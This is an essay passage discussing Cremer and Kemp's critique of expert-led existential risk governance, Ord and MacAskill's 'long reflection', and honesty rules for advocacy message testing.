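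Other questions are too technical for a public vote, such as whether a germ came from a laboratory. Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups solve problems better than groups of the most able individuals, but they rely largely on mathematical models, which are little evidence of how well residents would read gene sequences. Their argument is more convincing for choices between values, such as how much privacy to give up for an earlier warning. Kemp, Xu and colleagues, in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, suggest a sensible division of work on extreme climate change, in which assessments of catastrophic risk go to democratic deliberation.

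Some information can be dangerous to publish. A list of the germs that wastewater tests would miss could help someone plan an attack. But a few residents sworn to secrecy could still see the list, and secrecy has its own risks. Cremer and Kemp doubt that American nuclear secrecy did much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and say it weakened democratic control of the military.

Majorities may also neglect people who can't vote yet. Experts could try to protect future generations, much as judges protect minorities. But unlike members of a minority, who can sack their lawyer, unborn people can't complain that their guardian has misunderstood them or is using them as an excuse. Long-term policies must also survive elections, and if a government builds refuges that most voters don't want, the next government may close them.

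Experts therefore have a good claim to lead on some matters, and can say so honestly. Telling people "we will analyse the samples, and your representatives can dismiss us" offers them less of a say than "we will all decide this together", but is a better message if true.

### Who governs before the long reflection?

Under the "long reflection" that Ord and MacAskill propose, experts might lead the work on reducing existential risk, but humanity as a whole would make the final choices. This collective discussion would begin only once the risk was very low, a state Ord calls existential security.

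A reader of the 2023 post thought it would be easy to turn this into a radical form of deliberative democracy, but someone would still have to decide who takes part and how the discussion ends.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that the difficult choices can wait. Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think". Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. People can't avoid a dystopia without deciding what counts as one. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while others think faster progress is the threat. Cremer and Kemp accept that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike, so people can work together against those dangers without agreeing on an ideal future.

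As Cremer and Kemp describe it, the proposal doesn't specify who would govern in the meantime. Presumably existing governments, companies and international bodies would carry on, with whatever extra powers they needed to keep the risks low. If those powers included constant surveillance of everyone, few people would feel free to reflect on anything. Advocates could reduce this problem by insisting that emergency powers expire unless voters renew them.

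If reaching existential security took a century, almost no adult alive today would take part in the final choice. For them, the long reflection is a promise that other people will decide. Until then, they would have a say in their own future only through whoever governed.

### What may a message test change?

Under the rule that Rethink Priorities sets for its message tests, advocates should not "disguise their true beliefs".

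This rule allows an organisation to drop the word "longtermism" and start with a pandemic instead of the next million years. An advocate who fears extinction may campaign about jobs if they think the jobs policy is worth having for its own sake. If they would abandon it as soon as it stopped slowing down AI, they are disguising their beliefs. The rule also forbids them to deny that they care about the far future when a journalist asks.

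Changing a name can break the rule too. The well-liked term "global catastrophic risk reduction" doesn't mean the same thing as "existential risk reduction", though an advocate might conclude that it does because Rethink Priorities described the two identically in its American study. A famine that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if humanity fully recovered. By Cremer and Kemp's account, Bostrom thinks that spending limited resources on such disasters would be wasteful. If a foundation agreed with Bostrom but called itself a global catastrophic risk fund because the name tested well, its donors would reasonably expect it to help prevent such a famine.

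The rule covers what advocates believe, but calling a project shared is often a claim about who decides. An organisation could be open about all its beliefs and still mislead people by saying that a residents' panel "will decide" when its own board can overrule the panel. Even if a message test shows that people prefer "decide" to "advise", the organisation can honestly say "decide" only after giving the panel that power.
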